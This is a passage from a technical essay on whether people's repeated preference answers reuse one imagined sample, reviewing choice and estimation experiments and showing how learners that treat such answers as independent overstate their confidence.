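With β at about 3.2, this comes to 78.4%, the same as for a person who follows the majority of three scenes. The percentages also match under MOUNTAINS, so no one could distinguish the two models from one answer each, even with a million people who share the same reward.

Questions with a clearer answer could distinguish these particular models. If 90% of scenes favoured the sea, a person who pictured three would be right 97% of the time, compared with 93% for a softmax chooser with the same β. With enough data, a researcher could therefore check whether people follow the majority of three scenes, but could not learn anything about reuse from error rates alone.

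Pairs of answers are more useful. Two independent answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.784² + 0.216², or 66%, of the time. With reuse, the chance that two answers from the same block agree is

P(agree) = c² + (1 − c²) × 0.661

This gives an illustrative 75% at c = 0.5 and 100% at c = 1.

Even so, a learner that assumes independence could mistake reuse within a block for reliability. A softmax chooser with β at about 4.4 would be right 85% of the time, and so would also agree with themselves 75% of the time. To avoid this mistake, the learner must also compare answers from different blocks, which agree only 66% of the time whatever the value of c. A standard calculation suggests that an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 450 pairs of answers from the same block and 450 from different blocks. True-and-error models, which psychologists use to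 separate preferences from mistakes, also rely on repeated questions.

### A sample that the person never redraws

Someone might picture three holidays once and rely on them for the rest of their life. They would give the same answer if asked again a few weeks later, so only reminding them of other holidays could show whether the answer reflects a stable taste. If the reminder changes their mind, it is not obvious whether they had been mistaken all along or have only now formed a different preference.

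Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for one. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) supports this view with six experiments. In the first, 55 business students said whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball. Their prices seemed sensible relative to each other, even though the overall level depended on an irrelevant number.

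In the second experiment, 132 people named the payment they would require to listen to an unpleasant noise. They had already heard the noise, so they knew what they were pricing. Before naming a price, some considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents and others one of 50 cents. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups asked for more money when the noise was longer. The gap between the groups did not narrow significantly over nine rounds.

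A later experiment tested whether the first number mattered more than the latest. Forty-four people considered one offer for each of three different noises, either in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents or the reverse. For the third noise, those who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who started at 90 asked for 63, so the first offer had more influence than the latest. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people treat an early decision as a precedent and keep later decisions consistent with it. This is close to reusing a stored summary, although the experiments did not involve imagined scenes.

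If the first choice creates the preference, someone who always picks the mountains may not be making a mistake. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, questions whether people can reliably tell if a familiar activity is pleasant. If they can't, there may be no settled preference for a learner to find.

But Ariely and colleagues argue that a price linked to a social security number can hardly reveal a true preference. Few people would defend such a price after learning where it came from, and someone who rejected seaside holidays because three bad ones happened to come to mind might also want to reconsider. On this view, the standard for a true preference is what a person would choose after fuller deliberation. The choice of holiday also affects how well the holidays go. If real holidays vary as much as the imagined ones, someone who spends twenty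 holidays in the mountains under SEA would have done better by the sea on about fourteen of them.

Some evidence suggests that people's preferences can be stable even when the prices they state are not. In one experiment, higher social security numbers led people to demand more money to listen to the noise but did not affect how annoying they ranked it compared with events such as missing a bus. In another, the starting offer had no significant effect on whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise, but that test had only 44 participants and could easily have missed a real effect.

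Asking for comparisons instead of prices doesn't always solve the problem. In the last experiment, 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise. They first answered a hypothetical question in which the noise lasted either one minute or three. To avoid the drink, those asked about one minute were then willing to put up with an average of 82 seconds of noise, and those asked about three minutes with 162 seconds.

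Researchers disagree about how easily irrelevant numbers affect preferences. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2013) examined one reported failure to replicate the second experiment. It found the new results too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a sizable one, partly because nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less and had little room to fall.

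A larger experiment casts more doubt on the effect. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a die to produce a price and say whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it. People with high rolls then valued the wine only about 5% more than people with low rolls, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a small meta-analysis, Ioannidis and colleagues found that starting numbers affected valuations only when people might think the numbers were informative. In one earlier study, about a third of participants thought even their social security number was informative. If that explains the original results, people relied on a false belief about the number, which makes it easier to call their prices mistaken.

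The fuller-deliberation standard is hard to apply because nobody can list every relevant scene or say when a person has thought long enough. The order of thought may also affect the result. When Ariely and colleagues asked people to price the same five-minute noise, those who had just priced a shorter one asked for $5.56 and those who had just priced a longer one asked for $3.65. If careful deliberation also depends on where it starts, it may not lead to a single reward.

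A learner can be overconfident even if the person has no true preference, provided the person eventually thinks again and draws a new sample. Suppose the person answers "mountains" five times from one stored sample. If the learner treats the answers as independent, it assigns a 99.8% probability to MOUNTAINS and a 78% probability to a new sample also favouring the mountains. The correct probability for the new sample is 66%, because the five answers provide only as much evidence as one. Anyone can check such a prediction without deciding what the person really wants. But if the person never draws a new sample, the learner will predict their choices well, and only a standard other than those choices can reveal an error.

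### Remembering an answer or reusing a sample

A stored summary of a sample may be just a remembered answer, such as "I prefer the mountains." A person is reusing their earlier deliberation if they recall this answer and believe it, but not if they now lean towards the sea and say "mountains" to avoid contradicting themselves.

A related question can help separate trust in a stored general conclusion from a wish to seem consistent. After choosing the Alps over Cornwall, a person who trusts their general conclusion will probably also choose the Pyrenees over Crete. A person who only wants to seem consistent has less reason to, unless they notice that the questions are connected. Letting people answer privately should also help, because it should weaken the wish to seem consistent without weakening trust in a stored conclusion.

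The test is imperfect because one answer can logically commit a person to another. Ariely and colleagues give the example of someone who agrees to pay $25 for an average bottle of wine and then agrees to pay at least that much for a better one, even though the first decision may have been arbitrary. They point out that a person who remembered every past choice and wanted to avoid contradictions could appear perfectly consistent without having had any preferences beforehand.

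The difference matters because reminding people of other scenes may correct an unrepresentative sample but leave the wish to be consistent. That wish can also hide a real change of mind, so the learner may keep relying on an answer the person no longer believes.

### Using the same scenes for both options

Reusing the same imagined conditions for both options in a comparison can make people more accurate. Suppose someone judges Cornwall by imagining a week of sunshine and the Alps by imagining a week of rain. The weather may then affect their choice more than the places do. Imagining both places in the same weather makes the comparison fairer.

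A variation on the holiday example, again with illustrative numbers, shows how much this can help. Suppose the sea is better by 0.4 units on average, but each place's value varies between scenes, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The person averages three scenes for each place. If they use separate scenes for the two places, they choose wrongly about 31% of the time. If they use the same three scenes for both, and the two places' values correlate at 0.8 across scenes, much of the variation cancels out and they choose wrongly about 14% of the time.

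The benefit can become a problem if the same scenes are also used for the next comparison. Rain may spoil a beach more than a mountain walk, so three wet scenes could lead someone to choose the Alps over Cornwall and then the Pyrenees over Crete. If the scenes affect both comparisons equally, the chance of getting both wrong stays at 14%. Someone who imagined separate scenes for every place and every question would make more mistakes overall, but would get both questions wrong only 10% of the time. Over five questions, the chance of getting every one wrong would be 14% with reused scenes and 0.3% with separate ones.

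## Evidence on whether repeated human answers are independent

If a person reuses samples, their answers should be correlated in ways that their preferences can't explain. Researchers can check for this by asking one person the same questions many times, as long as the person's preferences stay the same.

Psychologists and economists have tested whether a person's repeated answers are independent because they often assume so in their own statistics. Most of the tests involve choices between monetary gambles, and researchers disagree about the results.

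### Twenty rounds of the same ten choices

In *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, Birnbaum (2012) reanalysed an experiment by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober. Eighteen people each faced ten different choices between gambles, and each choice came up 20 times, mixed in with other questions. A typical choice was between a 42% chance of $23.80 and a 33% chance of $26.60. Regenwetter and colleagues had assumed that each person's answers were independent (one answer carries no information about another) and identically distributed (the chance of each answer stays the same throughout the experiment).

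A made-up example from Birnbaum's paper shows how the independence assumption can fail. Someone answers two questions in each of 20 rounds and picks the first option half the time on each question. If the answers are independent, the person should pick the same option on both questions in about ten rounds. They do so in 16, so the answers are probably not independent.

With ten questions there are many such connections to check, so Birnbaum combined them by counting how many of the ten answers differed between each pair of rounds. If a person is cautious in some rounds and bold in others, two cautious rounds will differ little, while a cautious round and a bold one will differ a lot. The counts will therefore be more spread out than they would be if the answers were independent.

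Birnbaum estimated how much spread to expect from chance by shuffling the person's 20 answers to each question among the rounds, separately for each question. This keeps the number of times the person chose each gamble but breaks any connection between answers in the same round. He repeated the shuffle 100,000 times and called a result significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced as much spread as the real answers. He used the same method to test whether rounds close together in time had fewer differences than rounds far apart. Sample reuse could produce both patterns, because answers from the same block would be biased in the same direction.

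Four of the 18 people had significantly more spread than expected, and six showed a significant relationship between differences and time. Eight people had a significant result on at least one test. Chance alone would produce a significant result for about one person on each test.

One participant's answers were so spread out that none of the 100,000 shuffles matched them. This person chose the gambles coded as 1 in 19 of 40 choices in the first four rounds and in 145 of 160 choices in the remaining 16. They seem to have settled on a strategy early and kept to it. The answers clearly violate the independence assumption, but they don't show whether the person was reusing a sample, had learned how to do the task or had changed their mind about risk.

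### A dispute over the same data

Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, a group that included Regenwetter, rejected this conclusion. They used a different test, which counts how often a person changes their answer from one presentation of a question to the next. For someone who picks a gamble with probability θ each time, independently, the expected number of changes over 20 presentations is

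19 × 2θ(1 − θ) = 38θ(1 − θ)

At θ = 0.5, the expected number of changes is 9.5. Far fewer changes would suggest that the person tends to repeat answers, and far more that they tend to alternate. The full experiment contained 30 questions, including two further sets of gambles that Birnbaum had not analysed. Across 18 people and 30 questions, 17 of the 540 tests were significant (about 3%), no more than chance would produce.

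Birnbaum objected that this method examines each question separately, so it can't detect links between answers to different questions. Those links matter most for reward learning, which seldom uses exactly the same question twice. Another limitation is that the experiment spaced repeated questions far apart. Each person made 800 choices in one session, and the same question came up about once every 40 choices and never within 24 choices of its last appearance. If people kept using the same sample for 20 choices, it could affect many neighbouring answers without affecting two answers to the same question.

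Cha and colleagues also ran Birnbaum's tests on the other two sets of gambles. The table shows how many of the 18 people had significant results.

| Prizes | More spread than chance | Differences related to time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash, first set | 4 | 5 |
| Cash, second set | 6 | 5 |
| Goods such as coffee and books | 4 | 5 |

(The count of five in the first row is one lower than Birnbaum's because of a borderline case.) Nobody had significant results in all three sets. Cha and colleagues argued that, because the experiment mixed the three sets together, a person whose answers depended on each other should show it in every set. They also expected the effect to be largest for the goods, because people should recognise those questions more easily and remember their answers, but the goods produced no more violations than the cash did. This is some evidence that people were not repeating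 remembered answers. It is weaker evidence against the reuse of a general conclusion, such as "go for the bigger prize", which someone can apply without recognising the question.

Birnbaum answered that 20 answers per question are too few to expect a significant result from every person every time. Of the 108 tests, 29 were significant, compared with the five or so expected by chance, and rounds close together were more alike in 42 of the 54 cases. Birnbaum has the better argument, since weak tests can easily miss a real effect in one person but should not produce five times too many positive results across the group. Cha and colleagues did find that the tests' false-alarm rates are slightly uneven. When they simulated people whose answers were independent, between 4.2% and 6.4% of the results were significant at the 5% level, compared with 27% of the real results.

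Cha and colleagues also repeated the tests without the first four presentations of each question, in case people needed time to warm up. By their figures, the number of significant results fell from 29 to 13, which is still more than would be expected by chance. The participant who had settled on a strategy early no longer had a significant result for the first set of gambles. Some of the drop may come from having less data, but much of the original evidence seems to depend on people getting used to the task.

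Birnbaum and J. P. Bahra found stronger evidence in other experiments. They tested 136 people on blocks of 20 different choices, separated by other tasks. Eighteen people reversed all 20 answers from one block to another at least once. If answers were independent, the chance of this for a given pair of blocks would be less than one in a million. Something must have affected all 20 choices together and then changed between blocks. A change of rule, such as from favouring large prizes to favouring good odds, seems the more natural explanation, though an unlucky set of imagined outcomes might also do this.

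### True-and-error models

Birnbaum explains such results with a true-and-error model. In this model, a person has a "true" preference that stays the same throughout a block but may change between blocks. Each answer can also be an error, and the errors are independent of one another. Suppose the person truly prefers B in a fraction p of blocks and makes an error with probability e. If the same question comes up twice in a block, the probabilities are

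P(B) = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

P(B both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

Cha and colleagues argued that these models require independent answers. Birnbaum replied that the models treat errors as independent, but that the answers are independent only if the person's true preference never changes. In his example, the person truly prefers B with probability p = 0.63 and makes errors at a rate of e = 0.11, and so chooses B 60% of the time. If the answers were independent, the person would choose B twice in 36% of blocks, but the model predicts 50%.

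Cha and colleagues also said that if true preferences could change between blocks, the model would fit any data and so could not be tested. But the model predicts that within a block, people will switch from A to B as often as from B to A. Researchers can check this by asking each question twice per block, which Regenwetter and colleagues did not do. Researchers still use this approach. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (Fisher, Larue and Schmidt, 2025) applied a true-and-error model to people's choices about repeated gambles and found that the data conflicted with the simple decision rule being tested.

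A true-and-error model is a natural match for sample reuse, since a stored sample also stays the same during a block and can change afterwards. But the word "true" can be misleading. Suppose the person in the holiday example always prefers the sea on fuller reflection, and relies on the block's stored sample with probability c = 0.5. The person answers "mountains" 21.6% of the time and gives two different answers within a block 25.4% of the time. A true-and-error model fits these illustrative figures perfectly with e = 0.15 and p = 0.10. A researcher would conclude that the person truly prefers the mountains in one block out of ten, although under SEA they never do.

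The model can therefore show that answers within a block have a common cause, but not whether that cause is a change of taste or a new sample. A reward learner needs to distinguish the two because it should follow a real change in taste but average over a series of unrepresentative samples.

### Does one choice affect the next?

Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, ran what he believes is the first experiment designed specifically to test whether choices are independent in this sense. He had 204 people choose between a safer and a riskier lottery 100 times, in two sequences of 50 with a short survey in between. Twelve target pairs of lotteries appeared at the same positions in both sequences, but the pair just before each target was different. Wilcox picked these preceding pairs so that most people would take the riskier lottery in one sequence and the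 safer lottery in the other. People made the intended choice on them about 86% of the time.

If people tend to repeat their choices, they should take more risk on the target after a risky choice than after a safe one, and less if they tend to alternate. Wilcox scored a target as 1 if the person took the riskier lottery only after a risky choice, −1 if they took it only after a safe choice, and 0 in all other cases. The average score was 0.0069 (standard error 0.0084), which is not significantly different from zero.

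The preceding choices differed between the two sequences for about 76% of the targets. Allowing for this, a risky choice raised the chance of another risky choice by about one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 3 points.

Wilcox planned the experiment to have a 90% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, meaning that the odds of a risky choice are twice as high after a risky choice as after a safe one. In the holiday example, an odds ratio of 2 for mountain answers corresponds to a reuse probability of about 0.36. The result is therefore good evidence that strong carry-over between neighbouring choices is not typical for lotteries of this kind.

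The test checks only whether each choice is related to the one immediately before it. It could detect a sample that affected several consecutive choices, because neighbouring choices would then be linked. But if a questionnaire alternated between holidays and restaurants, the same holiday scenes might affect every second answer without linking any answer to the one just before it, and the test would not detect this.

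The test also assumes that nothing carries over between a person's two encounters with the same target, which are fifty choices apart. Wilcox defends this assumption by arguing that people remember recent events best, so any dependence should be easiest to find between neighbouring choices. He accepts that the assumption is open to doubt, and he did not test it.

Long-lived reuse would violate it, and the score could then fail to detect the reuse at all. The score depends on the difference between a person's two answers to the same target. If someone imagines losing at the start of the session and avoids risk from then on, they take the safer lottery both times, so the target scores zero. In the holiday example, a person with c = 1 who kept one sample for the whole session would always give the same answer and score exactly zero on every target. Someone whose answers were fully independent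 would also score zero on average.

Averaging across people could hide even short-lived dependence, because some might repeat their last choice while others alternated, and the two tendencies would cancel out. Wilcox acknowledges this and limits his conclusion to experiments like his own, in which people see one simple lottery choice per screen and are paid for one randomly selected choice. The screen shows everything relevant to the choice, so people may need to imagine or recall less than when they choose a holiday.

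Wilcox's result and Birnbaum's can both be correct. Wilcox measured whether one choice affects the next, while many of the patterns Birnbaum found develop slowly over hundreds of choices. If a person slowly became more cautious, their choices in distant rounds would differ, but neighbouring choices would not be noticeably more alike.

### Varying answers on purpose

People may also make their answers less alike than independence would predict. Many of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants varied their answers on purpose, and 29% paid a small fee at least once to have a computerised coin flip choose between two lotteries. In a separate experiment that raised the stakes tenfold for a single question, half of the participants still varied their answers across three consecutive repeats.

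If a person alternates between two options in this way, a mistake on one question makes a mistake on the next less likely, so their errors cancel out sooner than a learner that assumes independence would predict. Someone might also reuse scenes and hedge in the same session. A test of neighbouring choices could then show no dependence even though both processes affected the choices.

How often people change their answers doesn't show whether the answers are independent. If someone independently picks an option with probability p each time, the chance that they change their answer at least once in three tries is

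1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

In the holiday example, a person who pictures fresh scenes every time gives the right answer with probability 0.784, so there is a 51% chance that three of their answers will not all match. If half of all participants change their answers, everyone might be picturing fresh scenes, or half might be hedging while the other half never change theirs. Researchers would need many sets of repeats from each person to distinguish these possibilities.

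Agranov and Ortoleva favour deliberate variation partly because they assume that a person's tastes do not shift between consecutive repeats. They note that their data can't rule out a model in which tastes do shift that quickly. Judging by response times, people also behaved very differently when the repeats came in a row. Repeats that are spaced apart are probably more relevant to a reward learner, since few questionnaires include a warning that the same question will appear three times in a row.

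### Guessing the same number twice

Errors are easier to measure in repeated estimates than in repeated choices. If a question has a known answer, researchers can compare each estimate with it, without first having to decide what the person prefers.

In a 2008 experiment, Vul and Pashler asked people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second, different guess for each question, either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses should remove much of the error if the errors in them are unrelated, but none of it if both guesses contain the same error.

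To see how this works, call the two errors x₁ and x₂. The squared error of the average guess is

((x₁ + x₂) / 2)² = (x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂) / 4

Suppose both guesses have the same mean squared error, M, and the errors have correlation ρ, so that the average of x₁x₂ is ρM. (This correlation measures errors from the true answer, so it includes mistakes that everybody makes in the same direction.) The mean squared error of the average guess is then M(1 + ρ)/2, and averaging reduces the error by a fraction

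(1 − ρ) / 2

Vul and Pashler found that the reduction was about 6.5% when people made the second guess immediately and 16% when they made it three weeks later. The formula gives error correlations of 0.87 and 0.68 for these reductions.

Both are probably too high, because second guesses were less accurate than first guesses, and a less accurate second guess makes averaging less useful even if its error is unrelated to the first. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports the mean squared errors from the original experiment and from its own replication, which had 471 people in the immediate group and 140 in the delayed group. The last column of the table adjusts for the difference in accuracy between the two guesses.

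| Experiment | Delay | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Error correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vul and Pashler | None | 555 | 638 | 508 | 0.70 |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 0.55 |
| Steegen and colleagues | None | 589 | 615 | 541 | 0.80 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 0.69 |

(The mean errors for the original experiment imply somewhat larger reductions than the published ones, 8.5% and 17.5% compared with the first guess.)

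Averaging helped in all four groups, but the benefit of waiting between guesses is less certain. In the replication, averaging improved on the first guess by about the same amount after three weeks (50 points) as with no delay (48 points). Its improvement over the second guess was significantly larger after the delay, at 121 points against 73. In the original experiment, delay significantly increased only the improvement over the first guess. Steegen and colleagues conclude that the effect of delay needs more research. The two groups in their replication also differed in other ways, since one took part in supervised sessions for course credit and the other took part online for a chance to win cinema tickets.

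The much larger casino dataset of van Dolder and van den Assem suggests that averaging two guesses helps more when there is a delay between them. Averaging a player's first two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% when the player entered both at once, and by about 30% when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth about 15% of the time when entered together and more than 25% of the time after several weeks. But players chose the delay themselves. Unlike in the laboratory, second guesses in the casinos were more accurate than first ones, perhaps because players had learned something between guesses.

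These correlations reflect both reuse and fixed biases, such as a lasting belief that the United States has few airports. In the casino data, lasting personal biases varied about twice as much as random noise. A person's lasting ignorance about airports has no clear counterpart in a question about their own tastes, so high correlations between factual guesses may be weak evidence about preferences.

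The drop in correlation over time is more informative, because lasting ignorance should not fade much in three weeks. Suppose a fraction L of the squared error comes from lasting ignorance and the rest from samples. If two immediate guesses share a sample with probability c², and three weeks is long enough to clear every stored sample, the correlations are

ρ(immediate) = L + (1 − L)c²

ρ(after three weeks) = L

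The original experiment and the replication then both give a reuse probability of about 0.6. The casino correlations, which fall from just over 0.8 to about 0.5, give a probability of nearly 0.8. The agreement between the two laboratory experiments may be a coincidence, because the effect of delay is so uncertain.

These estimates are very rough and could be too high or too low. People who remember their first number may stay close to it without reusing the thoughts behind it, which would make c look too high. But Vul and Pashler told participants to give a different second guess, and casino players competing for a prize had little reason to enter the same number twice. Both would reduce the correlation between immediate guesses and make c look too low. If some samples last longer than three weeks, the formula also wrongly counts them as lasting ignorance.

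### Isolating reuse

The evidence for dependence is strongest across whole blocks of choices and between guesses that people make in quick succession. Wilcox found almost no evidence of it between neighbouring lottery choices. None of these experiments showed that sample reuse was the cause. Changes of strategy could explain much of the dependence between choices, and memory for earlier numbers could explain much of it between guesses.

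None of these experiments tested the comparisons that train AI systems. Developers could test them by repeating some comparisons within a session and again a week later, and measuring how often each rater gives the same answer. As in the holiday example, if agreement fell over the week, that would suggest reuse, and if it held steady, that would suggest reliability. The same test could be applied to moral questions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, because a person who gives the same verdict twice in an hour may hold a firm principle or may have the same vivid case in mind both times.

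Even a fall in agreement could have other causes, such as forgetting an earlier answer. A better experiment would control which scenes people have in mind, as the memory-cueing experiments did, and then ask about something else. For example, researchers could randomly give half the participants a set of three short holiday descriptions that favours the mountains, and the other half a set that favours the sea. Everyone would choose between Cornwall and the Alps and then, after the descriptions were removed, between Crete and the Pyrenees.

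Random assignment makes the two groups alike in their tastes and knowledge, so any difference between their second answers must come from the earlier scenes or from the choice based on them. In the holiday example, suppose everyone stores the three scenes they are shown. Under SEA, the chance of a second answer of "mountains" is then

after mountain scenes: c + (1 − c) × 0.216

after sea scenes: (1 − c) × 0.216

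The share of people choosing the Pyrenees differs between the two groups by exactly c. With c = 0.2, for example, it would be 37% in the first group and 17% in the second. About 80 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

Some participants should read the scenes but skip the choice between Cornwall and the Alps. If the scenes affect their later answer just as much, a wish to be consistent with an earlier choice can't be the reason. Others should picture several new holidays before the second question, which should weaken the effect if it depends on the stored scenes. The researchers could also randomly assign a delay of a minute, an hour or a day before the second question to find out how long a block lasts.

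## How treating comparisons as independent overcounts the evidence

Suppose the person in the holiday example keeps one set of three scenes for a whole questionnaire and answers "mountains" ten times. A single answer of "mountains" is 0.784/0.216, or about 3.63, times as likely under MOUNTAINS as under SEA. A learner that assumes independence applies this factor ten times:

(0.784 / 0.216)^10 ≈ 397,000

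Starting from even odds, the learner assigns MOUNTAINS a probability of 99.9997%. But the person consulted only three scenes, and the last nine answers repeated the verdict of the first, so the odds should be multiplied by only 3.63, which makes MOUNTAINS 78.4% likely.

If the person pictured new scenes for every question, ten wrong answers in a row would occur under SEA about once in 4.5 million questionnaires. If the person reuses one stored sample, they occur in 21.6% of questionnaires. The learner then always finishes with odds of 397,000 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis, and more than a fifth of the time those odds favour the wrong one.

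For values of c between 0 and 1, the correct calculation has to allow for both possible verdicts of the stored sample. Under SEA it is

P(ten "mountains" | SEA) = 0.216 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.216]^10 + 0.784 × [(1 − c) × 0.216]^10

and under MOUNTAINS it is the same with 0.216 and 0.784 swapped. The table gives the results, which are illustrative like the rest of the example.

| Reuse probability c | Chance of ten "mountains" under SEA | Correct odds on MOUNTAINS | Correct posterior |
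| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00002% | 397,000 to 1 | 99.9997% |
| 0.5 | 0.15% | 168 to 1 | 99.4% |
| 0.8 | 3.9% | 13 to 1 | 92.8% |
| 1 | 21.6% | 3.6 to 1 | 78.4% |

At c = 0.5, the small difference between 99.9997% and 99.4% matters once other evidence arrives, because odds multiply. Suppose the person's past bookings favour SEA by 1,000 to 1. A learner with the correct odds would then favour SEA by about 6 to 1, while one that assumed independence would still favour MOUNTAINS by almost 400 to 1.

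### The effective number of answers

Ten identical answers are a special case. A more general approach is to ask how precisely the average of n answers measures the person's chance of choosing the sea. With the reward held fixed, let each answer have variance σ² and each pair of answers have error correlation ρ. The variance of the total includes n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

Var(total) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

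Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

An average of m independent answers would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of answers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For positive ρ, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ as n grows and never exceeds it. Averaging more answers reduces the error specific to each answer, but not the error they share.

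In the holiday example, ρ is c² within a block. At c = 0.5, ten answers from the same block therefore count as about 3.1 independent answers, a hundred count as about 3.9, and the total never exceeds four, however many answers there are. At c = 0.8, the limit is about 1.6.

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Researchers now use the formula to assess panels of AI judges, which are language models that compare or grade answers in place of human raters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.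 Three judges from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. *RoPoLL* (2026) calls the limit of 1/ρ a "saturation law" and puts it at about two judges on two of its three datasets.

These correlations concern several judges who answer the same question, and sample reuse concerns one person who answers several questions, but the arithmetic and the effect on statistical conclusions are the same. Hossain and colleagues tested whether their ten judges significantly favoured the better of two sets of answers, using 100 pairs of answers at a time. For one type of question, counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of trials, while counting each pair once gave one in only 52%.

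The effective number describes how precise an average is and can mislead about other things. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. The judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any one of them alone, while the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did not meaningfully beat its best member. In the holiday example at c = 0.5, ten identical answers give odds of 168 to 1, almost the same as four independent answers (174 to 1), although the formula for an average gives an effective number of 3.1.

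### Many people or many samples

The harm from overcounting depends on whether the sample is redrawn. Suppose a learner collects ten answers from each of 100 people with the same reward, or ten from one person in each of 100 separate blocks, and models the probability of a single answer correctly. Each person or block brings a new sample, so unlucky samples appear alongside lucky ones in the right proportion, and the share of "sea" answers under SEA approaches 78.4%, as it would with fresh scenes. The estimate centres on the right reward, but the posterior is too narrow because the learner still treats the ten answers from each sample as independent.

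The size of this error comes from a standard result called the sandwich variance. Each answer pulls the estimate up or down. (In mathematical terms, the pull is the slope of the answer's log likelihood at the true reward.) Let J be the variance of the total pull from all the answers. Let H measure how sharply the log likelihood curves around its peak, which determines how confident the learner is. With plenty of data, the independence likelihood gives a posterior variance of 1/H, but the variance of the estimate is really

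(1/H) × J × (1/H)

The sandwich formula gets its name because J sits between two copies of 1/H. Miller (2019), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, sketches why the formula holds. When the estimate is close to the truth, its error is roughly the total pull divided by H, so its variance is J/H². If the answers are independent and the model is correct, J equals H and the formula reduces to 1/H. If errors are positively correlated, the pulls reinforce one another and J is larger. When the reward has several features, H and J become matrices, but the formula has the same form.

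In the holiday example, a learner might use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the reward gap, which is 1.29 for someone who chooses the sea 78.4% of the time. If it treats 1,000 answers as independent, H is 1,000 × 0.784 × 0.216, or about 169, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.077. If the answers actually come in 100 blocks of ten with c = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25, so J is about 550 and the true standard deviation of the estimate is 0.139. The 95% interval should then be about ±0.27, but the learner's is about ±0.15 and contains the right value only about 72% of the time.

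Computing J requires knowing which answers belong together. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review of statistical methods for comparisons, describes the usual approach of adding up the pulls within each person and measuring how much the totals vary from person to person. This requires many people, or many blocks from one person. A learner with a single block has only one total, so it has no variation to measure.

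Statisticians have demonstrated the problem most clearly with composite likelihoods, which multiply together simple parts of a model, such as the probabilities of pairs of measurements, when the probability of the whole dataset is too hard to compute. *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes* (Cooley, Davison and Ribatet, 2009) simulated correlated measurements at 20 locations, repeated 50 times. Each measurement belongs to 19 pairs, so multiplying the probabilities of all the pairs uses it 19 times. The resulting posteriors peaked in about the right place, but their 95% intervals contained the true mean only 16–23% of the time, depending on the settings and the algorithm. With the full likelihood, the intervals contained it 94–96% of the time.

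Syring and Martin (2018), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, measured the overcounting in the same example by looking for a weight on the composite likelihood that would make its 95% intervals contain the truth about 95% of the time. The weight was 0.015, which gave the 190 pairs the influence of about three. Correcting only for the use of each measurement 19 times would give a weight of 1/19, or 0.053. The weight had to be smaller because the measurements were also correlated with one another, and because a single weight had to suit both the mean and the variance. The resulting intervals had the right width for the mean but were slightly too wide for the variance.

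In the holiday example, ten answers from one stored sample should each have a weight of 0.1. *Bayesian inference for Gibbs random fields using composite likelihoods* (Friel, 2012) reports errors of a similar size on a 16 × 16 grid of two-valued cells, where neighbours tended to match. Multiplying the probabilities of overlapping blocks of cells gave posterior variances about four to eight times too small.

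These demonstrations show what happens when a learner multiplies dependent terms, but they provide little evidence of how large the effect is in questionnaires. People's answers are unlikely to cause as much overcounting as a method that deliberately uses each measurement 19 times. The size of the effect for people depends on c and block length, and the experiments on repeated answers give only rough estimates of c.

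### One person and one sample

With one person in one block, there are no other samples to balance an unlucky one. Suppose SEA is true and the stored sample favours the mountains. In the long run, the share of "mountains" answers approaches

c + (1 − c) × 0.216

A learner that assumes independence settles on whichever side is ahead, so it settles on the wrong one if this share is above one half. That happens when

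c > (0.5 − 0.216) / 0.784 ≈ 0.36

More questions then make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. At c = 0.5, about 61% of the answers are "mountains", and after 100 questions the learner will typically favour MOUNTAINS by more than a trillion to one. This will happen to about one person in five, since 21.6% of stored samples are misleading.

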